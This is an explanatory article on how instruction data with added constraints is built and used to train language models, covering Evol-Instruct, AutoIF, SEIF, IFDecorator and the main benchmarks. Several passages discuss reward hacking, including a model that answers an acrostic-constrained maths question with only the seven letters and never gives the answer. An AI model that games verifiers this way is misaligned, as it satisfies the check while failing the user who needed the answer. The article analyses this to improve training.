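# Training language models on instructions with added constraints

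## What are added constraints, and why put them in training data?

A constraint is an explicit condition on a response that a person states in addition to the task. For example, "Write a recipe for lentil soup" is a task, and "use at most six ingredients" and "number the steps" are constraints. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, add large numbers of constraints to training instructions, usually using a template or another language model to write them. The original instruction is called the seed instruction, and the resulting data is called constraint-augmented data.

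### How a pretrained model becomes an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. After this pretraining, it can continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since questions on web pages often come in lists. Further training teaches it to answer, and constraint-augmented data can be used at any stage of this further training.

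Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on instructions paired with example responses, which come from people or a stronger model. Training raises the probability of the example responses, so the model learns to imitate them. If an instruction includes a constraint, the example response has to meet it, or the model is trained to ignore it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one marked as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. Constraints make such pairs easy to produce. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) sampled responses from five models and paired responses that met every constraint in the instruction with responses that broke at least one.

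Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The model writes several responses to an instruction, a verifier scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The method suits mathematics because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. It also suits constraints, since a few lines of code can count words or look for a keyword. In a variant called IF-RLVR ("IF" stands for instruction following), the reward depends on whether the response meets the constraints.

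### Request, constraint and purpose

Take the instruction "Explain vaccination to a ten-year-old in at most 80 words." Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, write an instruction of this sort as a pair (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the request and *c* the constraints, and call the response *y*. Here *x* is "Explain vaccination to a ten-year-old" and *c* is "in at most 80 words". A good response might read:

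> Germs are tiny things that can make you ill. Your body has fighters that learn to beat them, but learning takes time. A vaccine shows your fighters a harmless piece of the germ, or a weakened one, so they can practise. If the real germ turns up later, they already know it and usually beat it before you get very sick.

That is 61 words, and a child could follow it. Now consider a response of 13 words: "Vaccination is when you get a vaccine. Vaccines are important. Ask a doctor." It too keeps within the limit, and the child learns nothing from it. Or suppose the model had written the good explanation and then carried on:

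> Your arm may feel sore for a day, and you may feel tired, because your fighters are practising. Being vaccinated also helps protect babies too young for the vaccine.

The full text is now 90 words, which breaks the limit. It still serves the child at least as well as before, perhaps better, because a sore arm is the sort of thing a ten-year-old worries about.

Constraint satisfaction is whether a response meets the constraints. In this example, a word counter can check it. The 61-word and 13-word responses pass, and the 90-word response fails. Response quality is how well a response answers the request, regardless of whether it meets the constraints. The 61-word and 90-word explanations do well on quality, and the 13-word one does badly. Yoon and colleagues measure quality by asking strong language models to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a response answers *x*.

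Neither measure depends on why the person wanted 80 words, but purposive interpretation does. It means reading an instruction in light of what the person wants to achieve, including what they left unstated. The term comes from law, where judges interpret a statute's words in light of what the legislature passed it to achieve. If the limit is there because children lose patience with long texts, 90 words probably do no harm, but they won't fit on a printed card with room for only 80. A purposive reading can therefore make a limit stricter as well as looser, so it doesn't always allow extra words. The 61-word explanation is the safe choice either way.

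People who build software on language models draw a similar distinction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Structured Output*, asked 51 professionals at one large technology company for cases where they needed to constrain a model's output. Most respondents wanted formats met exactly and lengths only approximately. But one respondent needed a video title of at most 100 characters because a longer title would be invalid.

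A hard constraint, such as a word limit, is one that a program can check, while a soft constraint needs judgement. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, contrast "write 450 to 500 words" with "write with a funny tone", whose standard is unclear. The distinction is not always sharp, because a program can misjudge even a simple text constraint. In one of their examples, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold type has complied by any sensible reading, but a naive text match marks it wrong. Real requests also often mix the two kinds of constraint, so *ComplexIF* (2026), a recent test of instruction following, checks format constraints by program and uses a judge model for constraints on meaning.

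It can also be unclear whether part of an instruction is the request or a constraint. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) sorts the constraints in real instructions into categories, one of which is the target audience, so "to a ten-year-old" could count as a constraint. In another of the paper's examples, a user wanted a blog post that answered eleven questions about toasters, from lifespan to warranty. The decomposition left "Write a blog post about toasters" as the task and turned the questions into ten constraints. Those constraints contained nearly everything the user wanted, so a response that met them all would be unlikely to miss the point. By contrast, a response could meet the word limit in the vaccination example without addressing the subject at all.

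### Why developers add constraints

One reason to add constraints is that ordinary instructions give a model too little practice at meeting them. People mostly write easy or moderately hard instructions, according to the paper that introduced Evol-Instruct, a 2023 method in which a language model rewrites instructions into harder ones. From chat logs, Ferraz and colleagues estimate that 30% of real requests contain some constraint. The estimate is rough (their automatic filter flagged 44%), but on either figure more than half of requests would teach a model nothing about meeting stated conditions.

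The other reason is that people and programs depend on those conditions. Of the 134 use cases that Liu and colleagues collected, about a quarter required a set format or template, and a similar share required a choice from a fixed list. Another 16% required valid JSON, a text format for data that programs read. If someone wants only the word "Positive" as a label for a film review and the model adds an explanation, the program that uses the label may not be able to read it. Respondents described writing custom code to repair such output and thought guaranteed formats might save up to dozens of hours a week.

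The same needs appear in software already in use. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) analysed 2,163 prompt templates from open-source projects. These templates are reusable instructions that an application fills in with a user's input. About 40% specified an output format or style, and 36% stated other kinds of constraints. Of these other constraints, almost half were instructions to leave something out, over a third were instructions to include something, and about a tenth set a word count. The paper also reports a small experiment on fifteen prompts that already described the desired JSON. Llama 3 70B returned only JSON 40% of the time with the original prompts, and every time once the prompts also included an instruction to provide no other text.

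Instructions for agents, systems that use software tools to act on a user's behalf, contain far more constraints. According to *SEIF* (2026), the 707 instructions in the AgentIF benchmark, taken from 50 real agent applications, average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each.

Hard constraints are also used partly because they are easy to check. Human raters are slow and expensive, and judge models make errors, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A program that counts words costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. That is a good reason to prefer hard constraints when designing a test or a reward, but it is unrelated to whether users want them.

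### What people ask for, and what templates ask for

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WildIFEval*, the largest collection of constraints from real chats. They started with a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models. They kept first messages in English, dropped requests for code, and used a language model to pick out the messages most likely to contain constraints. A second model split each message into separate constraints. This gave 7,523 instructions with 24,731 distinct constraints, a little over three per instruction.

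Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints into eight types. The two most common were demands to include or avoid something and demands to emphasize something, both of which concern content. The others concerned length, format, style, persona, quality and the editing of an existing text. Some of the instructions with many constraints were attempts to trick a model into saying things it should refuse to say. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a further bias in the source. Visitors to Chatbot Arena come to evaluate models, and their messages contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat, a log of people using a free chatbot for daily tasks.

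A smaller collection from a different source also shows that when people type into a chat window, the typical constraint is about what the response says. Ferraz and colleagues checked by hand 302 instructions from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. Of the 1,055 constraints in those instructions, 26.4% required the response to include some particular thing, such as both sides of an argument. Tone and writing style accounted for 5.9%, formatting for 3.7% and word counts for 2.7%. Both collections leave out requests for code and the prompts inside applications, so they probably understate how often exact formats matter.

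Template constraints differ from the ones users write. Zhou and colleagues drew up a list of 25 constraint types that many later projects reuse. It includes a ban on commas, a required count for a given letter and a rule that double quotation marks must enclose the whole response. Zhou and colleagues chose types that they thought were either easy to verify or common in practice, and ease of verification seems to have driven many of the choices. When Ferraz and colleagues compared the list with their real instructions, only 6.3% of the users' constraints matched any of the 25 types, and 11 of the types never occurred.

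How constraints are added to tasks matters as much as which constraints are used. Zhou and colleagues appended one to three constraints to each task at random, then removed illogical combinations and edited the rest by hand. In one of the resulting prompts, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, giving the name, place and year, in "less than 487 words", a limit no sensible answer comes near. The constraints fit the task even less well in a training prompt that Pyatkin and colleagues print. The model must solve a school problem about the most profitable price for potted flowers in at least 972 words, use the word "interview" at least five times, include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight six sections.

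A reader can't use purpose to interpret that instruction, because the pipeline picks constraints without regard to the request and no purpose connects them. Someone selling flowers, for example, has no need for the word "shoulder". The only way to do well is to follow each condition literally. This is an inference from how the data are made, and it doesn't by itself show what a model learns from them.

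There is still a case for contrived constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that theirs may seem "unnatural or contrived", but they wrote many of them to exercise basic skills, such as counting and copying, that more natural constraints also require. They gathered others from people who had tried them on models. Real users' constraints can be just as peculiar. For example, one message in WildIFEval asks for strict iambic pentameter.

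### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on constraint training comes from four tests. Zhou and colleagues built one of them, IFEval, from their 25 constraint types. It has 541 prompts, and a program checks whether each response meets its constraints. The strict score counts a response only if it passes as written, while the loose score also counts it if it passes once bold type or an opening or closing line is removed.

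IFBench, from Pyatkin and colleagues, works the same way with 58 new constraint types, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Its 300 prompts combine these with real user requests from WildChat. Because many developers train on the IFEval types, IFBench tests whether a model can follow constraints it wasn't trained on.

FollowBench covers content, situation, style, format and example constraints, and adds them to an instruction level by level to see where a model starts to fail. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) notes that FollowBench relies on strong language models as judges, which lets it test soft constraints that no program could check.

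AlpacaEval has no added constraints. A judge model compares a response with another model's response to the same instruction and picks the better one, so AlpacaEval comes closest of the four tests to measuring response quality. Its range of tasks is limited, though. *WildBench* (2024) counts over half of them as requests for information.

A model can therefore gain on IFEval and IFBench without becoming any better at answering people, and the reward in IF-RLVR has the same gap. In the notation of Yoon and colleagues, a verifier *v* returns 1 if the response *y* meets a constraint and 0 if it does not, and the reward for *n* constraints is the average:

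reward = [*v*(*c*₁, *y*) + … + *v*(*c*ₙ, *y*)] / *n*

The reward does not depend on the request *x*, so the 13-word non-explanation of vaccination earns full reward, while the 90-word explanation that a child would understand earns none. SFT does not have to share this defect, because an example response can be helpful as well as compliant, and developers can add other rewards to RLVR. Only experiments can settle whether models trained on added constraints come to neglect the request.

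## How does Evol-Instruct make instructions harder?

Evol-Instruct rewrites instructions over several rounds, and adding a constraint is one of six ways it can make them harder. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced the method and a model of the same name trained on the rewritten instructions. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) revised the paper under the same title, adding larger models and more tests. Several later pipelines reuse Evol-Instruct's prompts or general scheme.

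### Six ways to rewrite an instruction

The seed instructions were the 52,000 in Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers had generated with a language model from 175 human-written examples. In each round, ChatGPT received every instruction together with one of six rewriting prompts. A random draw decided which prompt, with equal odds for each. Five of the prompts are "in-depth" operations, which make the existing instruction harder:

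- **Add constraints:** add one more constraint or requirement.
- **Deepen:** increase the depth and breadth of the question.
- **Concretize:** replace general concepts with more specific ones.
- **Increase reasoning steps:** if the task takes little thought, rewrite it to require several explicit steps.
- **Complicate input:** add material to work on, such as a table, a formula or some code.

The sixth prompt, the "in-breadth" operation, is meant to widen the range of topics. It replaces the instruction with a new, rarer one from the same domain, with similar length and difficulty.

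The in-depth prompts share most of their wording. The rewritten instruction should be "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 but reasonable, and people must still be able to understand and answer it. The rewriter may add only 10 to 20 words. Xu and colleagues wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they thought a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalize worse.

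ChatGPT then answered each new instruction, with no guidance beyond the instruction itself. The pipeline discarded a rewrite in any of four cases:

1. ChatGPT judged that the rewrite added no information to the previous version.
2. The answer contained the word "sorry" and ran to fewer than 80 words, which suggested that the model had struggled.
3. The answer consisted only of punctuation and very common words such as "the".
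4. The rewrite had copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

After a failure, the previous version of the instruction went back into the pool for another attempt in the next round.

### One instruction through four rounds

"Give three tips for staying healthy" is a real Alpaca instruction. Here is an invented example of how four rounds might change it:

| Round | Operation drawn | Text added | Words added |
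|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concretize | to an office worker who sits at a desk for nine hours a day | 14 |
| 2 | Add constraints | None of the tips may take more than ten minutes of the working day. | 14 |
| 3 | Increase reasoning steps | Rank the tips by likely benefit, and explain step by step how you weighed them. | 15 |
| 4 | Deepen | Also explain what long hours of sitting do to the heart and the back. | 14 |

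The six-word seed has grown to 63 words. Only the ten-minute limit came from the operation for adding constraints, but the operations overlap. The requirement to rank the tips also constrains the response, although it came from the reasoning prompt.

If round 4 had drawn the in-breadth operation instead, the office worker and the ten-minute limit would have disappeared. The new instruction might have been about how Roman soldiers kept fit on long marches. Xu and colleagues give an example with at least as large a change in topic, in which "1+1=?" leads to an instruction about the role of chlorophyll in photosynthesis.

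The chance that a given round does not draw "add constraints" is 5/6. If every round succeeds, the chance of drawing it at least once in four rounds is therefore

1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 52%

Fewer than 52% of the final instructions would still carry a constraint from that operation, because an in-breadth rewrite can remove it. Let *p*ₜ be the share that carry one after round *t*. One operation in six adds a constraint and four leave any earlier one in place, so

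*p*ₜ₊₁ = 1/6 + (4/6)*p*ₜ

Starting from zero, this gives 17%, 28%, 35% and 40% after the four rounds. The training data combine the seeds with the output of every round, which lowers the overall share to about 24%. So roughly three-quarters of the data would have no constraints from the operation that adds them, though some would have constraints from other sources.

### The experiment

The four rounds brought the dataset to 250,000 instructions. The developers sampled 70,000 of them, to match the number of ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, and used SFT to train LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on the sample. In *WizardLM*, human raters preferred ChatGPT to the resulting model overall, by 40.8% to 28.0%, but preferred WizardLM on the hardest items, by 42.9% to 35.0%. ChatGPT scored higher on the hard items when GPT-4 was the judge, so the evidence that WizardLM had beaten its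 teacher, ChatGPT, on those items was mixed. All of these models are long obsolete, and the comparison is of historical interest.

In a better-controlled test in the 2024 version, Xu and colleagues trained two copies of LLaMA 13B on 70,000 instructions each, one on ordinary Alpaca-style instructions and the other on evolved ones. ChatGPT wrote the responses for both. The copy trained on evolved instructions scored 75.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.3% for the other copy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 37.2%, compared with 8.4%. In a separate test, the average score over nine benchmarks rose with each of the four rounds of evolution. These results are good evidence that rewriting the instructions helped.

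The Evol-Instruct experiments are much weaker evidence about added constraints than about the method as a whole. Xu and colleagues varied the seeds, the amount of data, the rewriting model, the model they trained and the number of rounds, but they did not remove one rewriting operation at a time. The improvement in maths, for example, might come more from the extra reasoning steps than from added requirements. They also did not measure how well the models satisfied constraints. None of the nine benchmarks is designed to test this, and the human raters in the 2024 version judged relevance, knowledge, reasoning, calculation and accuracy.

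*Optimizing Instruction Synthesis* (2024) tested two changes to Evol-Instruct separately on four models. Replacing the random draw of operations with a tree search, which explores different sequences of rewrites, raised AlpacaEval scores by 0.05 to 1.55 points. Enlarging the set of operations while keeping the random draw raised them by 1.0 to 3.4 points. The choice of operations therefore seems to matter, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of "add constraints".

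### Nobody checks the constraint

No step in Evol-Instruct checks that a response meets the constraint the rewriter added. Suppose the rewritten instruction asks for tips that take no more than ten minutes, and ChatGPT recommends a half-hour walk. The rewrite adds information and the answer is normal, with no apology, so the example passes all four discard rules. SFT then trains the model to imitate an answer that ignores the limit. The rules don't show how often this happened. Later pipelines add verifiers to catch such cases.

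Evol-Instruct also doesn't check that a constraint suits the purpose of the seed instruction. The rewriter is given the seed, so it can choose something relevant, unlike a template that adds keywords at random. But it is told to make the instruction harder for AI systems, and a constraint can do that without being useful to anyone. The only safeguard is the prompt's requirement that the result be reasonable. That may not be enough, since *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a similar method, found unreasonable constraints and nonsensical queries among its evolved instructions.

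Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, had a model make every constraint in a set for news articles harder, using a different rewriting prompt from Evol-Instruct's. The share of constraints that GPT-5 Mini satisfied fell from 95.1% to 71.8%. Two annotators also compared the model's constraints with ones that people had written and chose the more natural set. They favoured the model's constraints by 46% to 40% before the hardening, but by only 49% to 48% afterwards. According to Sharma and colleagues, the model usually makes a constraint harder by adding more details.

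The remedy was to harden only the constraints that a model satisfied without having seen them. Satisfaction then fell to 78.2%, and the annotators favoured the model's constraints by 7 points. The evidence on naturalness is thin, though, because it covers 25 instructions per method and the two annotators agreed only 60% of the time.

### Letting a model design the method

The six prompts took human expertise to write, and they don't suit every subject. Asking for faster code, for example, makes a programming task harder but makes no sense in a conversation. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Auto Evol-Instruct, which uses a model to design the prompts. It starts with one general prompt. The rewriter lists ways to make the instruction more complex, plans which to combine, carries out the plan under the same limit of 10 to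 20 added words, and checks the result for anything unreasonable.

A second model then improves that prompt. At each step it reads a batch of ten instructions and their rewrites, describes what went wrong, and revises the prompt to fix it. It does this five times in parallel. The pipeline tries out the five revised prompts on a development set *D* of 50 instructions and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate:

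λ = Σ *F*(*r*) / |*D*|

Here *r* is the response to a rewritten instruction, and *F*(*r*) is 1 if the response contains stock phrases that suggest the rewrite failed and 0 otherwise. If a response begins with "Thank you" and ends with a question mark, the rewrite has probably turned the instruction into a statement that needs no answer. If it contains "please provide", the rewrite has probably lost some of the original information. The process stops when the failure rate no longer falls or after a set number of steps, ten by default. The winning prompt is then used to rewrite the whole dataset.

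Zeng and colleagues also looked at 200 maths problems rewritten with the unimproved prompt. One was about how many crackers a man called Nedy eats in a week. In the rewrite, he eats them only after 5 pm, standing on one foot, blindfolded, while reciting the alphabet backwards. These conditions make the problem longer without changing the arithmetic. Another rewrite gave two different prices for the same chicken.

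The failure rate would probably not include the cracker problem, because a model can answer it without raising an objection. The written feedback did address such problems. After two steps, the revised prompt warned against irrelevant concepts and changing the nature of the problem. By step 12, it included a consistency check and a test of whether the problem could be solved. These additions protect the original task better than the 2023 prompts did, but they address whether a problem is coherent, not what a person might want from it.

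Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite instructions and trained separate small models for conversation, maths and code. MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns, and HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems.

| Training data | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | 6.88 | 84.08 | 56.90 | 57.90 |
| Evol-Instruct | 6.80 | 86.67 | 63.15 | 61.59 |
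| Auto Evol-Instruct | 7.51 | 84.41 | 70.74 | 65.85 |

With the small models, the automatic method did best on three of the four tests, and the handwritten prompts did best on AlpacaEval. The automatic method's biggest advantage was in maths, perhaps because a carelessly added condition can make a maths problem wrong or impossible. With larger models, it did best on all four tests. In a test on maths data, performance fell quickly after 12 steps of revising the prompt, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that the prompt had filled up with superfluous material. None of the four benchmarks directly measures whether a model satisfies constraints, and neither did the original WizardLM tests.

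### Smaller models as rewriters

Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, found that smaller models wrote better training instructions than larger, stronger ones. They compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters as rewriters, then repeated the comparison with Qwen 2 models of 7 billion and 72 billion. Each rewriter applied the Evol-Instruct operations to the same seed instructions in a fixed order, so the results did not depend on a random choice of operations. A single separate model wrote all the responses, so any difference between the datasets should come from the instructions.

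Hui and colleagues trained six models on each dataset after one round of rewriting and tested them on IFEval. With the Llama rewriters, all six models had strict scores 0.4 to 4.8 points higher when trained on the smaller rewriter's data. With the Qwen rewriters, five models scored 0.7 to 5.2 points higher when trained on the smaller rewriter's data, and the sixth scored 1.7 points lower.

The consistency across the six models is more persuasive than any single difference, since a score of around 35% on IFEval has a standard error of about 2 points. But all six learned from the same rewritten data, so they are not independent tests of the rewriter. Hui and colleagues found the same pattern when the Llama models devised their own rewriting plans using Auto Evol-Instruct's initial prompt, without the steps that revise that prompt.

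Zeng and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the rewriter raised their GSM8K score from 61.4% to 63.2% with Evol-Instruct, and from 64.4% to 70.7% with the automatic method. But the rewriter in their pipeline also appears to write the answers, so GPT-4 may have helped by writing better ones. Both results could hold if stronger models write better answers and smaller models write more useful instructions.

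Hui and colleagues suggest that smaller models write more useful instructions because larger models follow the rewriting prompt too closely and so produce a narrower range of results. They show that the 70B model tends to give its most likely next word a higher probability than the 8B model does. Their example of the "add constraints" operation fits this explanation. Starting from "Give three tips for staying healthy", the 70B model added that the tips should be actionable and suit a moderate lifestyle, with an explanation of how to fit them into a daily routine. This made the instruction 16 words longer. The 8B model described someone with a busy schedule, little time for exercise and a restrictive diet. Its version is 25 words longer than the original, over the 20-word limit, partly because it begins by announcing an additional constraint.

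The smaller model's constraints are also quite natural. They describe a person who might need the tips, which gives the request a purpose that the seed lacked. But no simple program could check whether a response suits that person.

The smaller models also raised difficulty faster. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge model rated the Alpaca seeds at 28, the 70B model's first-round rewrites at 53 and the 8B model's at 66. By the third round, the judge rated nearly 70% of the 8B model's instructions "very hard", but they were worse training data than its second-round instructions. A Llama 3 8B model scored 36.8% on IFEval when trained on the 8B rewriter's second round, 33.1% when trained on its third, and 35.1% when trained on the 70B rewriter's third. For code, *Instruction Fusion* (2023) likewise reports that the benefits of evolution stop after the third round. The WizardLM experiment's steady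 gains over four rounds therefore don't occur with every rewriter and subject.

### Matching difficulty to the model

A fixed number of rounds can make instructions too hard for one model and too easy for another. *SEIF* addresses this by training the rewriter, called the Instructor, alongside the model that learns from it, called the Follower. The Instructor adds constraints to a seed instruction, the Follower responds, and a frozen copy of the Follower judges what share *A* of the constraints the response meets. The Instructor's reward is 1 − *A*, so it is higher when the response meets fewer constraints. Another frozen copy filters out conflicting or invalid instructions, for which the Instructor's reward is zero. The Instructor and the Follower train in turns, with *A* as the Follower's reward.

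After three such cycles, the loose IFEval score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 73.9% to 78.6%. When the Instructor did not evolve, the score reached 75.9%, so adjusting the difficulty accounted for more than half of the gain.

*SEIF* uses a judge to check the response against the constraints, which Evol-Instruct never did. But the Instructor's reward does not depend on whether a constraint helps with the request. A pointless constraint that conflicts with nothing can pass the filter, and if the Follower fails to meet it, the Instructor gets the same reward as it would for a useful one.

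## How do later pipelines add constraints that can be checked?

Evol-Instruct can make an instruction harder by adding a constraint, but it never tests whether the answer meets that constraint. Most later pipelines attach a test to each constraint they add. The test is usually a short program, or a question for a judge model if the constraint is soft. The same test can remove bad examples from SFT data, label the better and worse responses for DPO, and supply the reward in RLVR.

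The pipelines differ in order and detail, but they share these steps:

1. **Choose a seed.** The request usually comes from real chats or from an existing instruction dataset.
2. **Draw constraints.** They come from a fixed list or taxonomy, or a language model invents them from examples.
3. **Check that they fit together.** "Answer in one sentence" can't go with "use four sections".
4. **Write a verifier** for each constraint.
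5. **Generate responses**, typically several per instruction.
6. **Filter.** Keep responses that pass, and discard instructions that look unreasonable or that no response satisfies.

Most of these checks test whether the constraints are compatible, whether the code matches the wording, and whether the response passes the code. Fewer checks concern the request. A constraint's purpose is even harder to check, because an invented constraint has no user who could explain why they wanted it.

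Conifer (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early pipeline, trained open models on a proprietary model's responses to constrained instructions. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) objected in *Self-play with Execution Feedback* that such data can be no better than the proprietary model that produced it. Their alternative, AutoIF, uses programs to check consistency.

### AutoIF

In AutoIF, a language model writes the constraints, the checking code and the test cases. It can get any of them wrong, so the pipeline uses each to filter the others.

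People first write a small set of single-condition constraints, and the model produces many more like them. The prompt specifies format constraints that a Python function can easily evaluate. It excludes writing style, metaphor and translation, so requiring a test narrows the range of constraints from the start.

For each constraint, the model then writes several functions that return True or False for a response. It also writes test cases, each with a sample response and the correct verdict. The pipeline runs every function on every test case and discards functions that don't run. It keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions give the expected verdict, and a function only if it gets more than half of the test cases right. This majority vote can remove mislabelled test cases and faulty functions, but it fails if the model misreads the constraint the same way every time, because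 the functions and the test cases then share the mistake.

The next step is back-translation, in which the model reads each surviving function and writes the constraint that the code seems to enforce. A small classifier compares this constraint with the original wording and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The pipeline drops the contradictions, about 15% of the total.

The pipeline adds user queries only at this stage, joining each constraint to 16 random ones from ShareGPT. It samples eight responses to each combination and keeps those that pass more than half of the functions. Random pairing can produce absurd instructions, such as a request for a two-word news article. The model therefore scores how well each response answers the query, and the pipeline drops anything below 8 out of 10.

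That score is AutoIF's only check on whether a constraint suits the request, and the prompt makes the check lenient. The prompt includes a warning to the judge that the response "may not be helpful" because it has to follow the constraint strictly. Even so, only 26% to 34% of samples passed, depending on which model ran the pipeline.

In AutoIF's DPO pairs, the better response passes more than half of the functions and the worse one fails them all. AutoIF also builds pairs from the test cases. The instruction in those pairs is the constraint without a request, so only compliance determines which response is better.

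Dong and colleagues measured how much the filters contribute. Training Qwen2-7B on data from Qwen2-72B, with SFT and then further rounds of DPO on Qwen2-7B's own responses, raised its loose IFEval score from 43.6% to 46.6%. The score was 0.8 points lower without back-translation, 1.4 lower without the query score, and 1.6 lower without the vote between functions and test cases. Without any filters it was 2.2 points lower, a loss of most of the 3-point gain.

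Using GPT-4 to run the whole pipeline, including writing the code and the responses, raised the score much further, to 59.5%.

### One constraint, from wording to code

One of AutoIF's published examples has the constraint "Keep your response under twenty words without sacrificing clarity". The function that checks it comes down to one line:

```
len(response.split()) <= 20 and len(response) > 0
```

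The code splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces, and returns True if there are at most twenty and the response isn't empty. A response of exactly twenty words therefore passes, even though the constraint is under twenty. Only a test case of exactly twenty words would expose this error.

The larger problem is that the code doesn't test for clarity, and back-translation is unlikely to catch the omission. The code would translate back as something like "use at most twenty words", which doesn't contradict the original wording because the original implies it. A filter that checks only for contradictions will tend to let through any function that tests just part of a constraint.

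Suppose a model is asked to explain vaccination to a ten-year-old and answers, "Attenuated antigens prime adaptive lymphocytes for an anamnestic response." This answer passes because it is relevant, roughly accurate and nine words long, even though it would not be clear to a ten-year-old.

In another published example, the code is wrong. The constraint requires five lines that rhyme AABBA, the pattern of a limerick. The function compares the last character of each line instead of the sound. It also checks for the pattern AAABB, so the first three lines must end in the same character, and so must the last two. A verse about decision trees passed without rhyming AABBA because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops. A limerick with ordinary punctuation could easily fail.

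Correct code can also accept a useless answer. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model being trained with verifiers as the reward. The prompt asked how many people in a random sample of 250 Americans would have allergies if one in five Americans does, and required the whole answer to be an acrostic of the word "EXAMPLE". The model wrote only the seven letters, one per line, which spell the word but don't give the answer, 50.

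### AutoIF in Russian

Tsymboi and colleagues at T-Tech adapted AutoIF to Russian. English verifiers often don't work for Russian, because its word endings and free word order give one rule many valid forms. They report their settings and the number of examples left after each step.

The pipeline began with 54 handwritten types of constraint from IFEval, AutoIF and IFBench. Given five at a time, a model wrote five more. For each constraint, it then wrote eight candidate functions to check it, with three test cases per function. The pipeline first removed test cases on which fewer than half of the functions gave the expected verdict. It then scored the functions again on the remaining cases and removed any with accuracy below 50%.

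A constraint was kept only if it had at least three surviving functions and five surviving test cases. Those cases had to include at least two responses that should pass and at least two that should fail. Otherwise, a function that always returned True could get a perfect score on a set containing only responses that should pass.

For back-translation, the pipeline measured how similar the original constraint was to the one recovered from the code. It removed a function if the similarity was below 0.6, and the whole constraint if more than 60% of its functions failed. Unlike AutoIF's search for contradictions, this can catch a function that omits much of the constraint. It may still miss a small difference that matters, such as AABBA versus AAABB.

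| Step | What was left |
|---|---|
| Generate new constraints | about 100,000 constraints |
| Remove duplicates | 72,000 constraints |
| Filter functions and test cases against each other | 50,000 constraints |
| Back-translate | 43,000 constraints |
| Attach each constraint to three existing requests | 131,000 instructions |
| Keep those whose response scored 10 out of 10 for answering the request | 62,000 instructions |
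| Sample eight responses and require one that passes every function | 26,000 instructions |

More than half of the random pairings did not get full marks for answering the request. This suggests that a randomly chosen constraint often doesn't suit the request, although some responses may just have been poor.

The same team also built a test set from constraints that people had written in requests inside the company. A model extracted the constraints, and AutoIF's filters then removed about two-thirds of the requests. Many of the remaining constraints specified which keys JSON output must contain, what type each value must be, and how long each field may be. People had wanted each of these constraints, which filters cannot establish for invented ones.

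### Adding constraints until a model struggles

AutoIF establishes that a program can test a constraint, but it doesn't control how hard the instruction is. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, added a loop that measures difficulty directly. It started with 21,000 instructions from open datasets and ran for up to five rounds:

1. In round *n*, a model takes the original instruction and makes it harder *n* times over. The pipeline also adds up to 3*n* random constraints from IFEval's types and updates the verifiers to match.
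2. A model checks that the new version keeps everything essential from the original and is still reasonable.
3. A solver, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, writes eight responses.
4. The pipeline calculates the pass rate, the share of the eight that meet every constraint.
5. If the pass rate is above 0 and no higher than 0.5, the instruction joins the training data. Otherwise it goes into the next round.

With eight responses, an instruction qualifies if one, two, three or four of them pass. Here is a simplified, invented example for "Explain vaccination to a ten-year-old":

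| Round | Constraints | Responses that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 80 words | 8 of 8 | too easy |
| 2 | at most 80 words; exactly five sentences | 6 of 8 | too easy |
| 3 | at most 80 words; exactly five sentences; no word longer than seven letters | 2 of 8 | keep |

The band suits reinforcement learning, which compares responses to the same instruction. If all the responses fail or all pass, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. The lower limit also helps rule out contradictory constraints, because if even one response has met all the constraints, they can't contradict each other, at least as the verifiers check them.

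After five rounds, 7,324 instructions were in the band and 10,772 still had a pass rate of zero. The high number of failures may be partly due to the design, because each round adds more constraints than the last and an instruction that is already too hard is unlikely to become easier. Guo and colleagues discarded the failures, along with maths, code and reasoning tasks, which left 3,625 instructions for training.

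Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7%. Without selecting instructions of the right difficulty, the score reached 79.1%, so the selection accounted for 4.6 of the 11.1 points gained.

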